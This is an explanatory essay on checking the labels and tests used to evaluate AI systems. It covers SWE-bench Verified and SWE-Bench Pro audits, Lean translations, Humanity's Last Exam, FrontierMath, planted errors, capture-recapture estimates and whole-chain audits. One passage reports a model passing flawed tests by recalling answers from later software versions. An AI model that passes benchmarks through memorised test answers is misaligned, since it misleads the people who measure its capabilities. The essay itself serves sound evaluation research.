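When a rater labels one program as working and another as broken, someone can check the label by running both. A test gives a program an input and compares the output with the expected one, so a broken program fails even if its code looks tidy. Running tests takes little effort, but writing them takes skill, and a person who misunderstands the task will build that misunderstanding into the test.

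The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a 2023 set of programming tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. An AI system receives a report and the project's code, and writes a fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. The project's developers wrote some of these tests to accompany their own fix, so they can require details that aren't in the report. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that it ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, the AI system's fix had to produce a warning in the exact words that the developers had chosen in a discussion the system couldn't read.

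OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such problems, in which 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately scored each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. This eliminated 68.3 per cent of the problems, probably including some sound ones, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

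A serious flaw could survive this rule only if all three developers missed it or thought it minor. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, gave the three reviews as their main reason for trusting the set. They also examined 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was flawed.

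By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function with a name that the problem description didn't give. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. The other 7 had various faults.

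The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems audited, which models often failed. A test that rejects correct patches makes models fail, so these problems are much more likely than the others to have such a test. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, which is a minimum if the engineers were right, because this audit didn't cover the other 362. Even this minimum is well above Brand and Denain's estimate. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes 5 to 10 per cent.

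Separate oversights by the developers who did the screening could have left about as many flaws as a shared blind spot, so they did not necessarily share one. Roughly 539 problems survived the screening, and if 16.4 per cent of those were flawed, about 88 flawed problems remained. If the 1,160 or so that the developers removed were all really flawed, then 7 per cent of the flawed problems escaped all three reviews, as would happen if three people each independently missed 41 per cent of flaws. If only half of the removed problems were flawed, each person would have to miss 51 per cent. These rates are high but believable, since OpenAI says the developers were not necessarily experts in the projects they were judging. The engineers in the later audit may also have had a stricter idea of what counts as serious.

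Whatever the cause, the clue that led to the flaws came from the models' failures, not from another round of reviews. That clue can disappear when a model remembers the answer, because the model can then pass a flawed test and the problem looks sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the report didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

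OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers examined each one and formed their own judgement before they saw the filter's analysis, which protected them from anchoring. They identified 249 broken tasks. The other 445 tasks didn't get this review, so the count leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

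Both audits mainly exposed tests that reject correct work. Tests can also accept wrong work, and examining a model's failures doesn't reveal that. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. A patch had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The tests tried only passwords that were already text, so they accepted 25 patches that would have failed on a password stored as a number.

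Yu and colleagues had language models write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. About 20 per cent failed, and the leading system's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. These figures depend on the new tests being fair. A test that requires an unstated detail would reject correct patches, a fault OpenAI found in many of the original tests. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that rejected patches equivalent to the original fix, but they used a vote among three language models to decide which patches were equivalent.

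### Checking a proof by machine

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check takes little effort once the proof exists, and a persuasive style can't influence it. But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the computer can't check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. A statement about positive whole numbers can become false, or trivially true, if the translation also allows zero.

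Epoch AI assembled 68 problems in Lean. An existing Google project had already translated 50 of them, and Epoch had an AI system translate the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch's staff say that they aren't experts in Lean and that errors may remain. If the translator and the reviewers misread a problem in the same way, a proof could be flawless and still not solve the original problem.

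### Looking it up, or giving experts more time

A reference book or a simple experiment is enough to check many factual labels, like the one about the boiling point. Questions at the edge of research take far more work to check, and the references may conflict.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions for AI systems, illustrates both problems. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question, and the exam's makers didn't require them to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, later used an AI search agent and outside specialists to compare 321 of the chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30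 per cent of the answers and supported about 50 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18 per cent. Outside evidence exposed many errors the first experts had missed, but it left some answers unsettled, and the two groups that used it reached different totals.

More expertise doesn't help much if the experts repeat the same kind of check. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and other mathematicians reviewed. Epoch AI, which runs it, had a random sample reviewed a second time, and this review found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI put the error rate for the original release at 7 per cent. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems,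 and that people would check the flags. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* recorded 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 per cent of the 350 problems in the earlier version.

If the 5 per cent and the 42 per cent counted the same kind of error in the same problems, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later count may include smaller errors and Epoch had added harder problems in the meantime, but the gap is very large. Epoch had chosen its sample for second review at random, as an auditor should, but the reassuring result still turned out to be wrong.

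Time is probably one reason a reviewer would read the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer would need just as long to check the answer that way. Reading the solution is quicker, but the reviewer can easily miss a gap that the author also missed.

### Raters from another population, and users

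A developer can also ask people with different training and habits to do the check. If raters at one company mark long answers as better because their guidelines praise thoroughness, raters with other guidelines may not. This costs more than adding another layer of reviewers from the same pool, since the newcomers have to learn the task. It can also fail because some habits are widespread. For example, the conference participants who gave higher grades to padded reviews were volunteers, not paid raters.

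A new group of raters may object only because its standards are different. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers, who control what goes into a project, whether they would accept AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR also included the original human fixes, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, although all of them had gone into real projects. Standards may have changed since then, or maintainers may differ from one another. METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. A developer who brings in outside raters likewise needs to include some items known to be good, to see how often the raters object even to those.

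The best evidence about advice may come later, from the people who followed it. A cook who follows answer B at 3,000 metres will take the pasta out too early and can report this the same evening. Someone who acts on praise for a hopeless business plan may not find out for a year, and by then may have forgotten the conversation or blame the economy. Users who reply to a follow-up survey may also differ from those who don't.

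One user's outcome is weak evidence about whether a single label was right. Suppose 60 per cent of people lose money after a model praises a weak plan, compared with 50 per cent after it criticises the plan honestly. One user's loss then raises the odds that praise was the wrong answer by a factor of only 1.2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need to assign the two kinds of answer at random, with nearly 400 users in each group. Follow-up surveys are therefore better for testing a habit that affects thousands of labels, such as rewarding praise, than for correcting labels one at a time.

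### Known answers and planted errors

Most projects can't get outside evidence for every label, so they get it for a few items and use those to measure their raters. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes such a system at the medical AI company Qure.ai, where three annotators transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each annotator receives 30 recordings at a time. Trusted staff have already completed 3 of them, and the annotator doesn't know which. Khan chose this method because agreement between annotators can't reveal a mistake they share.

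The method is only as good as its answer key. At Qure.ai, the trusted staff are doctors, administrators and the most senior annotator. A doctor is less likely to confuse the names of two diseases. But if the senior annotator mishears a regional expression the same way the others do, an annotator who gets it right will lose marks. OpenAI's developers had all passed a test its own engineers wrote, which may have taught them to look for the flaws those engineers knew about.

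Known-answer items can also miss rare blind spots. If a blind spot affects 1 recording in 50, 94 per cent of Qure.ai's batches contain no hidden item that tests it. Even when a batch does contain one, a single mistake barely changes an annotator's average. To find a blind spot with known-answer items, a project has to group the results by type of item and look for types on which nearly everyone fails.

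Planted errors also allow a simple estimate of how many real errors a batch contains, assuming reviewers find both kinds at the same rate. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors and also report 30 real ones, the estimate is about 50 real errors. But if the real errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only 20 per cent of them, the batch contains 150.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels, from subtle to blatant, and most AI reviewers found more of the blatant ones. A project can use such levels to measure how quickly detection falls as errors get harder to notice. But Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ in mix from the errors scientists make.

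The deeper limit is that people plant only faults they can think of. A rater who believes that water boils at 95 °C at 3,000 metres would never plant that figure as a mistake, and might instead plant the correct figure, about 90 °C.

Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for faults that the existing check misses. They had a language model write many slightly faulty versions of a correct patch, kept those that passed every test, and wrote new tests to catch them. They also tested lines of code that no existing test had reached. Together, these methods strengthened the tests for half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2 per cent in an earlier project. A rating project could have a model change one fact in each of a thousand good answers, then study the changes that most raters overlook. Its staff would learn about gaps that none of them had listed, but they would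 still miss faults that the model couldn't invent or that nobody involved would recognise as faults.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives another estimate, as in the earlier example of human and AI reviews of one paper. Biologists call the method capture-recapture, because they count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next:

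estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors in a batch of labels, reviewer B finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 50. The reviewers have found 47 between them, so only 3 seem to be left.

Errors that neither reviewer can see don't change the estimate. If the batch has 30 of them, the true total is 80 rather than 50, and 33 are still unfound. The estimate is also too small because errors that are easy for A to find are usually easy for B too. It is therefore best read as a minimum, unless the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error. A third reviewer from the same pool could find only the same 50 errors, so their results would seem to confirm the estimate.

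Outside evidence can correct the estimate of total errors. Suppose someone with reference books checks a random part of the batch and finds 20 errors, of which the reviewers had listed only 12. The reviewers then found about 60 per cent of all errors, not 94 per cent, so the total is about 78 rather than close to the 47 they found. This works if the check catches errors the reviewers cannot see as readily as those they can. If it misses some of the same errors, 78 is also too low.

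### An audit of the whole chain

A developer with 100,000 finished labels could use these methods to find out what its meta-reviewers contribute. The auditors would begin with a random sample of all the labels, including those that everyone had approved. Checking only suspicious items, as OpenAI did, finds more flaws per item. If 16.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, a random sample of 138 problems would have contained about 23 flawed ones, compared with the 82 that OpenAI found. But the random sample would have allowed an estimate of the flaw rate in the whole set. A project can do both if it keeps the two sets of results separate.

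The auditors would then work out the right answer for each sampled item without seeing the label, the rater's reason or either reviewer's verdict. They would run the code, look up the facts or consult a specialist, and record the evidence they used. They would mark the items that no evidence could settle, because forcing an answer on those would add the auditors' own opinions to the answer key.

Only after that would they open the earlier verdicts and count. Suppose they settle 500 items and obtain these invented results.

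| Layer | Wrong labels that reached it | Approved | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 60 | 27 | 33 (55%) |
| Meta-reviewers | 27 | 22 | 5 (19%) |

The 19 per cent is the catch rate that the developer needs. The auditors also need to count how many correct labels the meta-reviewers objected to. If they objected to 19 per cent of those too, their objections were no better than chance. With only 27 wrong labels, the true catch rate could be from about 8 to 37 per cent, so a developer who wants a more precise estimate needs a larger sample.

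To find out why all three layers made the same mistake on 22 items, the auditors could mix those items with others and give them to fresh raters from the same pool, with the labels hidden. If most of the fresh raters also choose the wrong answer, the error is common in the pool, and the developer needs outside evidence for items of that kind. If most choose the right answer, raters in the pool can avoid the error but the review process missed it, perhaps because the reviewers copied the label or rushed. Hiding labels or allowing more time might then be enough.

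Such an audit can cost much less than the meta-review it tests. If a specialist who charges $60 an hour spends half an hour on each item, and the auditors have to examine 560 items to settle 500, the audit costs $16,800. Ten minutes of meta-review for each of the 100,000 labels, at $20 an hour, costs about $333,000. The audit directly corrects only a handful of labels, but the developer learns whether the meta-review is worth the money. The result won't stay valid forever, because new guidelines and new kinds of prompt can bring new blind spots.

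### Questions of taste and value

A meta-reviewer cannot show that most raters are mistaken about which of two eulogies is more moving, or how bluntly a model should criticise a business plan, because there is no independent answer to check their ratings against.

Many labels mix fact and taste, but a project can separate them. For the boiling-point item, it could ask raters whether the temperature is right and, separately, which answer is more pleasant to read. Auditors could check the temperature judgments against a table. The other judgments would remain a record of what people prefer, and a developer could decide that a pleasant style never makes up for a wrong temperature.

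On questions that are purely matters of taste, the main risk is that the raters differ from the people who will use the model. Suppose 80 per cent of the raters prefer blunt criticism but only half of the users do. Every layer of review drawn from the same population as the raters will tend to confirm that preference. A survey of 400 randomly chosen users would measure their preference to within about 5 percentage points and reveal the difference. The developer could then record the split instead of a single winner, or let users choose the tone.

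Wider representation is the most anyone can offer here, but it has limits. Someone has to decide whose views count. A survey of users leaves out relatives who never use the model but are affected by its advice on a family quarrel. People in a broad sample can also share a prejudice, and an even broader sample may only confirm it. Those who think the majority is wrong can argue against it, but they can't refute it with a measurement.
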